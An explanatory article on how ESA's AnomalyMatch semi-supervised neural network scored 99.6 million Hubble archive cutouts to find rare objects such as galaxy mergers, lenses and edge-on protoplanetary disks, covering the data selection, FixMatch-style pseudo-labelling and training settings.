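# How the AnomalyMatch neural network searched the Hubble Legacy Archive

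## What is AnomalyMatch, and what was it built to find?

AnomalyMatch is a computer program that ranks astronomical images by how unusual the objects in them look. Pablo Gómez and David O'Ryan, researchers at the European Space Agency (ESA), built it around a neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns from examples. They used it to score 99.6 million small images from the public archive of the Hubble Space Telescope, which took about two and a half days of computing, and then examined the highest-ranked images by eye. In *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) report that the top 5,000 images yielded 1,339 distinct objects. Nearly half were merging galaxies, and they found no earlier publication on more than 800 of the objects.

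### Why rare objects go unnoticed in the archive

Hubble has been in orbit since 1990. The Hubble Legacy Archive, the public collection of its processed observations, contains tens of thousands of datasets, according to ESA/Hubble's press release announcing the search, *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026).

Survey telescopes scan the sky and record whatever is there, whereas astronomers apply for time on Hubble to observe a specific object at given coordinates. Hubble's camera also records everything else in the field. In their CERN Courier article *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight* (2026), O'Ryan and Gómez point to the background galaxies and foreground objects scattered across every exposure. An astronomer who requested an image of a star cluster has no particular reason to study the faint objects around it, but those objects enter the archive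 with the rest of the image. An unusual object in Hubble data is therefore either the intended target, which at least one astronomer already knew about, or something else in the field that perhaps nobody has ever looked at closely.

Astronomers have mostly found such objects by searching images by eye or by luck. Volunteers on Galaxy Zoo, a project in which members of the public classify galaxies online, can also mark a galaxy as "odd". Neither approach is practical for an archive of this size. A person who looked at each of the 99.6 million images for one second, without ever sleeping, would need a little over three years, and one second is not long enough to tell many of these objects apart. Volunteers also disagree, so a project needs several opinions on each image. At least 40 people viewed each galaxy in one Galaxy Zoo collection that Gómez and O'Ryan (2025) used for testing in *AnomalyMatch*.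 At that rate, the Hubble images would require about four billion viewings.

### The objects

AnomalyMatch was originally built to find edge-on protoplanetary disks. A protoplanetary disk is the flat cloud of gas and dust around a young star, from which planets form. According to NASA's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive*, the disks in question are inside our own galaxy, so they are far closer than anything else on the list. Seen from the side, a disk appears as a dark lane with glowing material fanning out above and below it, and resembles a hamburger or a butterfly. Often a narrow jet shoots out at right angles to the lane. Because the disk blocks the glare of its star, astronomers can measure the disk's thickness and how the dust has settled, which is much harder from other angles.

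Most of what O'Ryan and Gómez found was something else, chiefly galaxy mergers. When two galaxies pass close to each other, gravity pulls their stars and gas into long tails and bridges, which astronomers call tidal features. O'Ryan and Gómez count any interacting system as a merger, from the first distortion to the final coalescence, but they rely on tidal features to recognise one, which favours the later stages. Large galaxies grow by absorbing smaller ones. This takes hundreds of millions of years, so astronomers piece the process together from snapshots of many systems at different stages.

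Two galaxies that only happen to lie along the same line of sight can look much like a merger. O'Ryan and Gómez classify these pairs separately, as overlapping galaxies, when their disks overlap in the image without any distortion. Astronomers can use such pairs to measure the dust in the nearer galaxy from how much it dims the farther one's light.

A gravitational lens also depends on a chance alignment. The gravity of a foreground galaxy bends the light of a galaxy far behind it into an arc, or into a full ring if the alignment is exact. The shape of the arc depends on how mass is distributed in the foreground galaxy, including dark matter, which no telescope can see directly. The lens also magnifies the distant galaxy, so astronomers can study it in more detail. O'Ryan and Gómez reserve the term "gravitational arc" for the same effect on a larger scale, when a whole cluster of galaxies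 bends the light. Astronomers can use these arcs to map the dark matter around the cluster.

Sometimes the background object is a quasar, a galactic nucleus made so bright by matter falling onto its central black hole that it looks like a point of light. The lens then produces several images of the quasar, often four arranged around the foreground galaxy in a pattern called an Einstein cross. Fewer than 50 crosses are known, O'Ryan and Gómez write in CERN Courier. The light in each image has travelled by a different route, so when the quasar flickers, the change appears in one image before another. Astronomers can use these delays and a model of the lens to calculate the Hubble constant, the present rate at which the universe is expanding. Another way to measure it is useful because the value derived from the afterglow of the early universe does not match the value derived from distances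 to nearby galaxies.

Jellyfish galaxies are found in clusters, where thin gas fills the space between galaxies. A galaxy moving through this gas meets something like a headwind, which strips away the galaxy's own gas into trailing tendrils. Gas piles up into a bow shock on the leading side, where new stars probably form faster. Because stars form from gas, astronomers can use these galaxies to study how a galaxy's surroundings can affect how it evolves.

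An ordinary ring galaxy has a wide gap in its disk and a ring of stars around the outside, and astronomers are still researching how such rings form. A collisional ring galaxy forms when one galaxy passes straight through another, sending a shock wave outwards through the disk that sets off a burst of star formation. Its ring is brighter than an ordinary one and often bent, and the other galaxy may still be visible nearby. Astronomers can use these galaxies to study star formation with an identifiable cause, but there are few of them because the collision has to be almost perfectly aligned.

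How rare these objects are varies a great deal. O'Ryan and Gómez give rough sizes for the samples that astronomers had already assembled:

| Object | Size of existing samples |
|---|---|
| Galaxy mergers | A few thousand |
| Overlapping galaxies | Up to 2,000 |
| Ordinary ring galaxies | Several hundred |
| Jellyfish galaxies | Rarely more than 200 |
| Lensed quasars, all kinds | Fewer than 200 |
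| Edge-on protoplanetary disks | No more than 25 |

A few thousand examples are enough to train a neural network in the usual way. Twenty-five are not.

### Labels, and why a handful is too few

A neural network that classifies images takes in a picture as a grid of brightness values, one for each pixel, and outputs a number that indicates which category the picture belongs to. AnomalyMatch has only two categories, so it needs only a single output between 0 and 1, which Gómez and O'Ryan call the anomaly score. The network computes this score through many layers of simple arithmetic, using millions of adjustable values called weights.

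Training a network means finding good values for its weights, which requires labeled images. A label is a person's judgment of one image, here either "anomaly" or "nominal". "Nominal" means anything that isn't an anomaly, whether an ordinary galaxy, a field of stars or a defect in the image. The training software compares the network's output with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over many images. If training succeeds, the network also gives sensible answers for images it wasn't trained on. Researchers call this supervised learning when every training image has a label.

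Training often goes badly when there are few examples. If the only labelled anomalies are three disks, many settings of the weights will separate them from the nominal images, including plenty of settings that have nothing to do with disks. All three might tilt to the left, for example, or sit on an unusually dark background. Training does not penalise the use of such a coincidence, so the network can score all three perfectly and miss a fourth. This problem, called overfitting, is less likely with thousands of examples because the coincidences mostly cancel out.

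The rarity of anomalies also makes it harder to train a network to find them. If one image in 10,000 were an anomaly (nobody knows the true share in the Hubble archive), a network that labeled every image nominal would be right 99.99% of the time. Plain supervised training would then have very little error left to correct, even though the network had found no anomalies.

A common remedy is fine-tuning, in which researchers take a network already trained on a large, general collection of images and train it further on the new task. Gómez and O'Ryan note that even this often takes a few hundred labelled examples, while catalogues list only tens of edge-on disks and tens of quadruply lensed quasars. A single dataset may contain fewer than ten examples, since not every known object appears in it. Gómez and O'Ryan therefore designed AnomalyMatch to train on unlabelled images as well, and to let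 an astronomer add labels between rounds of training.

### What counts as an anomaly

O'Ryan and Gómez define an anomaly as an astrophysical object with "morphological characteristics which deviate notably from the general population". This definition depends only on morphology, or shape. Their preprint of the paper used a looser definition, in which an anomaly was an outlier that differed from the general population "primarily" in morphology.

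The narrower wording fits the data they had. The images are greyscale, all taken through one filter, and they had no direct access to other data, such as spectra or distances, while training the network and scoring the archive. A galaxy with a bizarre chemical make-up would count as nominal if its outline were ordinary. So would one that had doubled in brightness since the previous exposure. Ordinary galaxies can also be mistaken for anomalies, because a spiral arm in the right place can look like a lensed arc, and only follow-up observations or a model of the lens would show which it is.

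"Notably" has no numerical threshold, so in practice a person decides, based partly on what they find scientifically interesting. O'Ryan and Gómez classed many high-scoring images as nominal, such as odd-looking star fields and defects that lined up with a star, even though they considered them anomalous compared with the rest of the data, because they were not of much value to astronomers. They counted mergers as anomalies while calling them reasonably common. An anomaly in this sense need not be unexplained or especially rare.

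### The two papers

Gómez and O'Ryan described the work in two papers, with Gómez as first author of one and O'Ryan of the other. Gómez's paper explains the program and tests it on standard image collections. Its first preprint, dated 7 May 2025, lists O'Ryan as the only co-author. The revised version, which a journal accepted on 15 June 2026, adds Laslo Ruhberg and Maria Teresa Nardone.

O'Ryan led the paper on the Hubble search, with Gómez as co-author. That preprint also dates from May 2025. *Astronomy & Astrophysics* received the manuscript on 14 May, accepted it on 13 October and published it in December, on the 16th according to The Debrief's *Hundreds of Anomalous Celestial Objects Hidden in Hubble Space Telescope Data*. ESA and NASA announced the result on 27 January 2026. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) also gives 27 January as the publication date, which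 looks like a mistake, since Scientific American's report on the announcement, *AI reveals 800 never-before-seen ‘cosmic anomalies’ in old Hubble images*, also puts publication in December.

The search predates any of the publicity. Gómez and O'Ryan already cited the scoring of roughly 100 million Hubble images in the method preprint of 7 May 2025, and in the Hubble paper they call the search a test run during development. An early version of AnomalyMatch therefore scored the archive, and the method paper accepted in 2026 describes a later version.

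## What were the 99.6 million images?

For AnomalyMatch, O'Ryan and Gómez reused a set of images from an earlier search for interacting galaxies, described in *Harnessing the Hubble Space Telescope Archives* (O'Ryan, Merín and colleagues, 2023). That search used Zoobot, a neural network trained on the classifications of Galaxy Zoo volunteers, and produced a catalogue of 21,926 interacting systems. While checking the candidates by eye, O'Ryan also set aside objects that were interesting for other reasons, including 189 gravitational lenses or lensing galaxies, 18 jellyfish galaxies and nine edge-on protoplanetary disks.

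Each image is a cutout, a small square taken from a much larger Hubble image and centred on one entry in a catalogue. The contents of the set depend on which large images and catalogue entries O'Ryan and colleagues used.

### One camera, one filter

ESA keeps a copy of the Hubble archive, about 100 terabytes of data from every instrument and filter. O'Ryan and colleagues used only images taken by the Wide Field Channel of the Advanced Camera for Surveys (ACS) through F814W, a filter that passes near-infrared light. Of these, they used only the finished mosaics, which numbered 9,527. To make each mosaic, Hubble's standard software combined the exposures of a field into one image, subtracted the glow of the sky, removed cosmic-ray marks and corrected for electric charge lost while the detector was being read out.

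O'Ryan and colleagues chose F814W because it had the most files. F606W, a visible-light filter, was second with about 6,000. Using several filters together would have given colour images, but Hubble has observed many fields in only one or two. Of the 21,926 interacting systems, 45% also had measurements in F606W. Only 6.1% had measurements in all three filters used to make colour pictures, so requiring all three would have excluded most of the sample.

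O'Ryan and Gómez say they kept to one camera and one filter for consistency. A galaxy's apparent shape changes with wavelength, since young stars stand out in bluer light and old stars in redder light. If the network had been trained on some galaxies seen in F814W and others in F606W, it would have had to handle differences between filters as well as differences between galaxies.

### The catalogue behind the cutouts

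Detecting every object in nearly 10,000 mosaics would have taken a lot of computing, so O'Ryan and colleagues took the positions from the Hubble Source Catalogue. Astronomers at the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs Hubble's scientific operations, compile this list from the archive's images. *Version 1 of the Hubble Source Catalog* (Whitmore, Allam and colleagues, 2016) describes the method. The software first makes a single deep image from all those that one camera took during a visit, a block of observing time lasting up to several hours. The program SExtractor then finds sources brighter than the background, in most cases by at least three times the noise, and records their positions and brightness. Finally, the software compares the lists from different visits and links detections that appear to be the same object.

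The first version contained 30 million objects. The second, released in September 2016, had about 92 million, according to *Hubble Catalog of Variables* (2017). O'Ryan and colleagues used version 3.1, which dates from 2019.

They kept only the entries that the catalogue marks as extended, to exclude stars. A star is so distant that it is effectively a point, which the telescope blurs into a small spot of predictable size, whereas most galaxies cover a larger area. *A Partial Near-infrared Guide Star Catalog for Thirty Meter Telescope Operations* (2024) describes the marking as a flag based on brightness measurements, 0 for a point source and 1 for an extended one. One such measurement is the concentration index, which STScI's user guide, *Hubble Source Catalog*, recommends for separating stars from extended sources. It compares the light inside a small circle around the source with the light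 inside a larger one, which adds relatively little for a star and a good deal more for a galaxy.

The exact number of entries that passed this selection is unclear. O'Ryan and colleagues give 126 million, while O'Ryan and Gómez, who used the same set two years later, give 99.6 million. O'Ryan and Gómez do not explain the difference of about 26 million when they describe the data.

### Cutting and storing the images

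For each catalogue position, the software had to find a mosaic that covered it. The usual astronomical function takes about half a second to test one position against one mosaic. O'Ryan and colleagues instead used Shapely, a software package made for working with maps, and treated each mosaic's outline as a polygon and each source as a point. This cut the time per test to about six microseconds. Testing each of the 99.6 million sources once would take 19 months with the usual function and ten minutes with Shapely.

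They also avoided downloading the mosaics by working on ESA Datalabs, an online platform where a user's program can read the archive's files directly. The program made all the cutouts it needed from one mosaic before opening the next, with an average of more than 10,000 cutouts per mosaic. Making 10,000 cutouts took roughly as long as downloading one mosaic would have. The whole project, including training Zoobot and searching for interacting galaxies, took three months.

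Each cutout is 150 by 150 pixels and covers a square of sky 7.5 arcseconds wide, about 1/240 of the full Moon's width. That works out to 0.05 arcseconds per pixel, the size Whitmore and colleagues list for ACS images, so the cutouts are at the mosaics' full resolution. NASA said in its announcement that the cutouts were "just a few dozen pixels" on a side, which is too low, but its figure of 7 to 8 arcseconds is right.

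Every cutout is the same size, so a distant galaxy may occupy a small patch in the middle while a nearby one extends past the edges. In a minority of cutouts, small position errors in the mosaics put the source off-centre, but O'Ryan and colleagues found that it was always in the frame.

The mosaics record a far wider range of brightness than a screen can show. The software therefore set a lower and an upper brightness limit, converted the values between them proportionally to shades of grey, and saved the result as a single-channel JPEG. This conversion, called a stretch, makes the background look brighter around faint objects than around bright ones. JPEG compression also loses some detail, which O'Ryan and Gómez accepted in exchange for smaller files.

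The cutouts are stored in about 1,000 files of roughly 100,000 images each. The files use HDF5, a format that packs many images together so that a program can read them in bulk. At one byte per pixel, an uncompressed cutout is 22,500 bytes, and 99.6 million of them come to about 2.2 terabytes. That would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, and JPEG compression reduces it further.

### Fewer objects than images

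SExtractor looks for separate patches of light, and a large galaxy can contain several. For example, each bright clump of forming stars in a spiral arm can become its own catalogue entry, which is known as shredding. O'Ryan and colleagues made one cutout per entry, so a shredded galaxy appears in the set several times, centred on a different part each time. O'Ryan and Gómez found that the largest sources could appear up to five times. These sources often filled the frame and showed little detail, and AnomalyMatch gave them low scores. Smaller, more distant galaxies were affected less, though a minority appeared up to three times.

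Repeats had other causes besides shredding. O'Ryan and colleagues also found entries for background objects seen through a larger galaxy, and entries for sources that did not exist. Repeat visits may have added more. The cutouts are named by "source ID", which identifies a single detection, so a galaxy that Hubble observed three times could have three cutouts. The catalogue also has a "match ID", which groups detections that seem to belong to the same object. O'Ryan and colleagues did not use the match IDs because they did not want to lose separate galaxies in an interacting pair, or merging galaxies with more than one core. Instead, they removed duplicates after the classification. Match IDs would probably not have fixed the shredding anyway, since they link detections at the same position and the clumps of a galaxy are at different positions.

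The 195,688 cutouts that Zoobot scored most highly had about 3.6 source IDs for each real object. The top 5,000 cutouts in the AnomalyMatch search showed 1,339 objects, a similar ratio of 3.7. At 3.6 IDs per object, all 99.6 million cutouts would show about 28 million objects, but that ratio probably doesn't hold for the full set. Both networks favoured disturbed galaxies, which tend to be clumpy, and Zoobot also gave high scores to cutouts centred on an ordinary neighbour if an interacting galaxy was visible in the same frame.

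The area of sky covered also indicates how much the cutouts overlap. Laid side by side, the 99.6 million cutouts would cover about 430 square degrees. Whitmore and colleagues put the combined area of all the ACS images in version 1 of the catalogue at 21 square degrees. On those figures, an average spot in the images would appear in about 20 cutouts. Version 3.1 includes more ACS images, but even if the area had doubled, the average would still be about ten. Some overlap is expected, because two real galaxies a few arcseconds apart each get a cutout that includes the other.

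Many of the cutouts don't show a galaxy. In the Andromeda galaxy, the Magellanic Clouds and globular clusters (dense balls of old stars), the stars are so crowded that their images overlap, and the catalogue software can record a group of stars as one extended source. The concentration index doesn't separate these groups from galaxies, because a star's neighbours add light to the larger circle just as the outskirts of a galaxy would. Whitmore and colleagues used one cut on this index to remove both extended sources and blended stars when they wanted clean measurements of single stars. They also found that SExtractor tended to merge regions with a bright background into large "extended" objects. STScI improved the handling of such regions in ACS images for version 3, but O'Ryan and colleagues still found star fields throughout the extended sources.

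O'Ryan and Gómez write that many of the images are star fields, but neither paper gives the share. In the earlier project, when O'Ryan and colleagues tried Zoobot on the first 500,000 cutouts, it gave high scores to so many star fields and clusters that they added 1,250 star fields to its training images as examples of what to reject.

Other cutouts are not centred on real objects. STScI warns of false entries around bright stars and along the spikes of light that radiate from them. It advises users who want to remove most of these entries to discard sources that appear in only one image. O'Ryan and colleagues do not mention such a filter among their selection criteria. The 99.6 million is therefore a count of catalogue entries, and the number of distinct galaxies must be well below it.

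### "The entire archive"

In their list of contributions, O'Ryan and Gómez describe their work as the "first comprehensive systematic anomaly search of the entire HLA", meaning the Hubble Legacy Archive. Their introduction is more careful and states that they searched primarily ACS images taken through F814W. The difference is considerable, as the figures that Whitmore and colleagues give for version 1 of the catalogue show:

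| Camera | Images in version 1 | Filters | Area (square degrees) | Used for the cutouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide Field Planetary Camera 2 | 29,146 | 38 | 30 | No |
| ACS Wide Field Channel | 9,021 | 12 | 21 | One filter |
| Wide Field Camera 3, ultraviolet and visible | 4,772 | 47 | 5 | No |
| Wide Field Camera 3, infrared | 6,763 | 15 | 5 | No |

ACS supplied 18% of these images, and the search used only those taken through one of its 12 filters, F814W. The other two cameras also have a filter named F814W, but the search did not include their images. The catalogue draws on three of the 12 instruments that have flown on Hubble, and those three account for most of the sources Hubble has recorded. The search left out a smaller share of the sky than of the images, because Hubble has often observed the same field with more than one camera or filter.

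According to STScI's *Version 3.1 of the Hubble Source Catalog*, the catalogue includes ACS and Wide Field Camera 3 data only if they were public by 1 October 2017. Fields that Hubble first observed after that date had no entries and so supplied no cutouts, even if suitable mosaics existed when O'Ryan and colleagues made the set. The catalogue also omits about 30% of the images from the cameras in the table, for reasons such as poor quality or a moving target, which excludes many pictures of planets and comets. Astronauts installed ACS in 2002, so the catalogue drew on about 15 years of ACS observations, although NASA's announcement referred to Hubble's "35-year archive".

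AnomalyMatch searched the extended sources in version 3.1 of the catalogue that fell within an ACS mosaic taken through the F814W filter. STScI has since released a larger list, *Version 4 of the Hubble Source Catalog*, published on 30 June 2026, which adds eight years of observations and contains 37% more images from the ACS Wide Field Channel.

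## How does the network learn from a few labelled images?

AnomalyMatch scores each cutout with EfficientNetLite0, a small convolutional neural network. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and records how well each patch matches each filter. The first layers detect simple patterns such as edges and spots, later layers combine these into larger shapes, and the last layer turns the result into the anomaly score. Gómez and O'Ryan chose EfficientNet because it is accurate for the amount of computing it needs, which matters with 99.6 million images to score.

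The network starts with weights from training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs of everyday things such as guitars and oranges. Many of the filters it learned there are useful from the outset, because galaxies also have edges, curves and textures. Gómez and O'Ryan then fine-tune all the layers, so training can change every weight. Researchers with few labels often retrain only the last layers, because adjusting fewer weights reduces the risk of overfitting. Changing every weight lets the network adapt to faint grey smudges on a dark background, but it also makes overfitting more likely when labels are scarce.

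EfficientNet can take images of different sizes. Gómez and O'Ryan resized their test images to 224 by 224 pixels. For Hubble they used 150 by 150, the size of the cutouts. This avoided losing detail to resizing and gave the network less than half as many pixels to process. In the software's instructions, they advise against going below 96 by 96. A thin arc or a faint tail can disappear when an image shrinks too far.

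### Two classes, one of them rare

Gómez and O'Ryan put every kind of anomaly into one class. Separate classes for mergers, lenses and disks would have required labelled examples of each, and they began the Hubble search with only three labelled anomalies, all disks. The single class has to cover objects that look nothing alike, such as a lensed arc and a jellyfish galaxy, and they acknowledge that this could limit the method when the anomalies are very varied.

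AnomalyMatch learns from images labelled nominal or anomalous, so an astronomer can mark a camera defect as nominal however strange it looks. Many other programs for finding anomalies use no labels and look for images that differ statistically from the rest, so they can have trouble telling an interesting object from noise.

For a labelled image, the training software measures the error, or loss, with binary cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If a disk gets a score of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a score of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than an uncertain one. For a nominal image, the correct label's probability is one minus the score, so a score of 0.01 gives a loss of only 0.01.

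The software processes images in batches and adjusts the network's weights once per batch. O'Ryan and Gómez started with three labelled disks and 128 labelled nominal images. Gómez and O'Ryan's tests used batches of 16. If the software drew 16 of the labelled images at random, about two batches in three would contain no disk.

To avoid this, the software oversamples the rare class by making images with rarer labels more likely to be chosen. Gómez and O'Ryan do not give the exact probabilities, but a common choice is to make both classes equally likely. A batch of 16 would then contain eight disks on average, so each of the three would appear two or three times. The repeats add no information about what other disks look like, and they give the network more chances to memorise these three. This is one reason the network also trains on unlabelled images.

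### What an unlabelled image contributes

AnomalyMatch handles the unlabelled images with a method developed at Google Research. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined two older ideas. One is pseudo-labelling, in which the network's own output serves as a label for an image that has none. The other is consistency regularisation, which trains the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. For one unlabelled cutout, a training step goes as follows:

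1. The software makes a weakly altered copy (a weak augmentation), for example by flipping the cutout left to right or cropping it slightly.
2. The network scores this copy.
3. If the network gives either class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. A score of 0.95 or more makes the cutout an anomaly, and a score of 0.05 or less makes it nominal. Anywhere in between, the software ignores the cutout for this step.
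4. The software makes a strongly altered copy of the same cutout (a strong augmentation), and the network scores that too.
5. The software treats the pseudo-label as correct and computes the cross-entropy for the strong copy's score.

A cutout that fails the threshold can pass later in training. Sohn and colleagues found that few images pass at first and more pass as the network improves. Training therefore begins with the easy images without anyone selecting them.

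For the strong copies, AnomalyMatch uses RandAugment, which picks alterations at random from a list that includes rotation, shearing (slanting the image), shifting, and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness. The list also includes posterisation, which reduces the number of grey levels, and solarisation, which inverts the bright pixels. Gómez and O'Ryan do not list the ranges, but they started from those of an earlier program for satellite images. That program allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 30% of the image's width, which would be 45 pixels in a Hubble cutout.

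The pseudo-label alone would teach the network little, since it is the network's own output. The strong copy makes the task harder. For example, the network may score a spiral galaxy as nominal partly because of how bright the background is. If the background is much darker in the strong copy, the score moves away from the pseudo-label. Training reduces this difference by adjusting the weights so that the network relies more on features that survive the change, such as the regular shape of the arms.

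The alterations can also remove the feature that makes an object anomalous. A large shift can push a tidal tail out of the frame, and posterising to 16 grey levels can erase a faint one. Training would still push the network to score the strongly altered copy as an anomaly. This is a reason to produce the pseudo-label from a copy close to the original.

Sohn and colleagues tested what happens without the difference in strength. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 250 of the images labelled. When they altered both copies strongly, training broke down early. When they altered both weakly, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, barely better than guessing. Leaving the first copy unaltered made the network overfit its own pseudo-labels.

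They also varied the threshold:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images used | Wrong pseudo-labels among them | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

A higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels, and Sohn and colleagues concluded that accuracy matters more than quantity. However, the differences between thresholds above 0.75 are small and were measured with only one set of 250 labelled images.

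### The loss function

In each step, the software adds the error on the labelled images to the error on the unlabelled ones. Gómez and O'Ryan write out only the total. The two parts below follow Sohn and colleagues, adapted to two classes. The cross-entropy between a label *y* (1 for anomaly, 0 for nominal) and a score *s* is

$$H(y, s) = -y \ln s - (1 - y)\ln(1 - s)$$

The supervised loss is its average over the *B* labelled images in the batch:

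$$L_{\text{sup}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(y_i,\ f(\alpha(x_i))\big)$$

Here *f* is the network, *xᵢ* is a labelled image and α makes the weak copy, since labelled images also get slight alterations. The unsupervised loss covers the *M* unlabelled images:

$$L_{\text{unsup}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} c_j\, H\big(\hat{y}_j,\ f(A(u_j))\big)$$

In this formula *uⱼ* is an unlabelled image, *A* makes the strong copy and *ŷⱼ* is the pseudo-label. The factor *cⱼ* is 1 if the weak copy passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. The total is

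$$L = L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda L_{\text{unsup}}$$

Gómez and O'Ryan set λ to 1, which gives the two averages equal weight.

As an example, take an unlabelled cutout whose weak copy gets a score of 0.02. The network gives the nominal class a probability of 0.98, which passes the threshold, so the pseudo-label is nominal. If the strong copy then gets 0.30, the nominal class has a probability of only 0.70, and the penalty is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. The software changes the weights so that similar strong copies will score lower. Other scores give other results:

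| Score of weak copy | Pseudo-label | Score of strong copy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Nominal | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.02 | Nominal | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | Nominal | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 0.80 | None | Any | 0 |
| 0.97 | Anomaly | 0.30 | 1.20 |

A cutout with a weak score of 0.80 adds nothing to the unsupervised loss, even though it may show an object that an astronomer would want to see. It still counts in *M*, so when few images pass the threshold, the unsupervised loss is small and most of the total loss comes from the labelled images. By default, the software uses five unlabelled images for every labelled one. A batch with 16 labelled images therefore has 80 unlabelled ones, and the penalty of 0.36 would add about 0.0045 to the total.

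### When nearly every pseudo-label is nominal

The ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, but almost all the Hubble cutouts are nominal. If one cutout in 10,000 were an anomaly, only about one batch in 125 would include an unlabelled anomaly, and that anomaly might not pass the threshold. The network therefore learns mainly what nominal images look like from the unlabelled images.

This is useful because the nominal class is very varied, and an astronomer can label only a tiny part of it. If an astronomer labels one star field as nominal, the scores of similar star fields fall. Some drop below 0.05, and the software starts using those as nominal examples too. Gómez and O'Ryan report that one or two labelled examples of an image defect are enough for AnomalyMatch to give such defects low scores.

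The same process can make the network miss an anomaly. If a lens gets a score of 0.03, its pseudo-label is nominal, and training lowers its score further, probably along with the scores of similar lenses. Researchers call this confirmation bias. A high threshold removes uncertain pseudo-labels but not confident mistakes, and anomalies that resemble none of the labelled ones are most at risk. An astronomer who finds the image can correct the error between rounds of training, but the interface shows the highest-scoring images first by default.

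In the extreme case, the network could score every image near zero. All the unlabelled images would then count as nominal, and the unsupervised loss would almost vanish. But the labelled anomalies would raise the supervised loss, especially with oversampling. If every image scored 0.02, the supervised loss would be about 1.97 for a batch that was half anomalies, but would average only 0.11 for batches drawn at random from the first 131 labelled images.

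Oversampling also affects what a score means. If half the labelled images in each batch are anomalies, the network learns as if anomalies were as common as nominal images. If scores were accurate at that ratio, a score of 0.95 would mean odds of 19 to 1 that an image is an anomaly. In an archive with one anomaly per 10,000 images, the same evidence would mean a chance of only about one in 500. This is not an estimate for AnomalyMatch, because the many nominal pseudo-labels push scores down again, but it illustrates why the threshold of 0.95 gives weaker protection against false anomalies than against false nominals. O'Ryan and Gómez did not calibrate the scores, and they state that the scores are not probabilities.

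Sohn and colleagues tested an extension called distribution alignment, which adjusts the network's outputs so that the classes appear in the same proportions as in the labelled images. It reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels from 11.4% to 9.5%. It would have been a poor choice for the Hubble search. Anomalies made up 375 of the final 1,400 labelled images, so distribution alignment would have pushed the network to treat about 27% of the archive as anomalous. Gómez and O'Ryan do not include it in their description of AnomalyMatch.

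### From satellite images to galaxies

Gómez and Meoni (2021) developed *MSMatch*, which came between FixMatch and AnomalyMatch, to classify satellite images by type of land, such as river, forest or industrial area. They kept FixMatch's training method but replaced its network with EfficientNet. They also adapted it to multispectral images, which record more wavelength bands than the red, green and blue of an ordinary photograph. Labelling satellite images also takes an expert's time, while satellites constantly supply new ones.

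One of their test collections, EuroSAT, has 27,000 images in ten classes. Gómez and Meoni trained the network on a limited number of labels, with and without the unlabelled images:

| Labels per class | Accuracy without unlabelled images | Accuracy with unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.8% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 54.6% | 96.0% |
| 50 | 78.0% | 97.6% |
| 300 | 93.9% | 98.1% |

Gómez and Meoni set the unsupervised loss to zero for the first column and changed nothing else, so comparing the two columns isolates the effect of the unlabelled images. Unlabelled images help most when labels are scarcest. Sohn and colleagues had found the same on CIFAR-10. With four labels per class, their error rate was 11.4% when they used unlabelled images and 64.5% when they did not.

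These results do not carry over directly to a search for anomalies, because each class in both collections made up a substantial share of the unlabelled images. A network that had learned to recognise a few rivers could find many more among the unlabelled images and learn from those too. AnomalyMatch can do this with star fields and ordinary galaxies, but not with edge-on disks if the unlabelled images contain only one or two. O'Ryan and Gómez had to add more anomalies to the training set by hand, through the labelling rounds.

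The choice of labelled images also matters. Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with a single labelled image per class. With randomly chosen images, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. With the most typical images of each class, the median accuracy was 78%, and with the least typical it was 10%, the same as guessing. Three labelled disks is a similarly small number, so a different three could have led the network to favour quite different objects in the first round.

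AnomalyMatch keeps the weak and strong copies, the threshold and the EfficientNet network. Gómez and O'Ryan reduced the classes to two, added oversampling and involved an astronomer between rounds of training. They also greatly shortened the training, because in their tests the network overfitted the first labels when rounds were longer.

### Published settings

Gómez and O'Ryan list the settings for their tests on standard image collections and say they chose these settings based on the results of Gómez and Meoni and a later study.

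| Setting | Sohn and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Gómez and Meoni, EuroSAT | Gómez and O'Ryan, tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images per batch | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| Unlabelled images per labelled one | 7 | 7 | 5 (software default) |
| Learning rate | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0075 |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | Several values | 0.00075 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
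| Weight of unsupervised loss (λ) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training steps | About 1 million | 500,000 | 100 per round, three rounds |

The learning rate controls how far the weights move in each step. Gómez and O'Ryan use a learning rate and batch size that are each a quarter of Sohn and colleagues' values. A smaller batch gives a noisier estimate of which way to move the weights, so researchers often reduce the learning rate in proportion. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, which smooths some of the noise.

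Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which discourages the network from relying heavily on a few features and so limits overfitting. Sohn and colleagues found that with few labels, a weight decay value ten times too large or too small could lower accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Gómez and O'Ryan used a value one and a half times theirs, well within that factor of ten.

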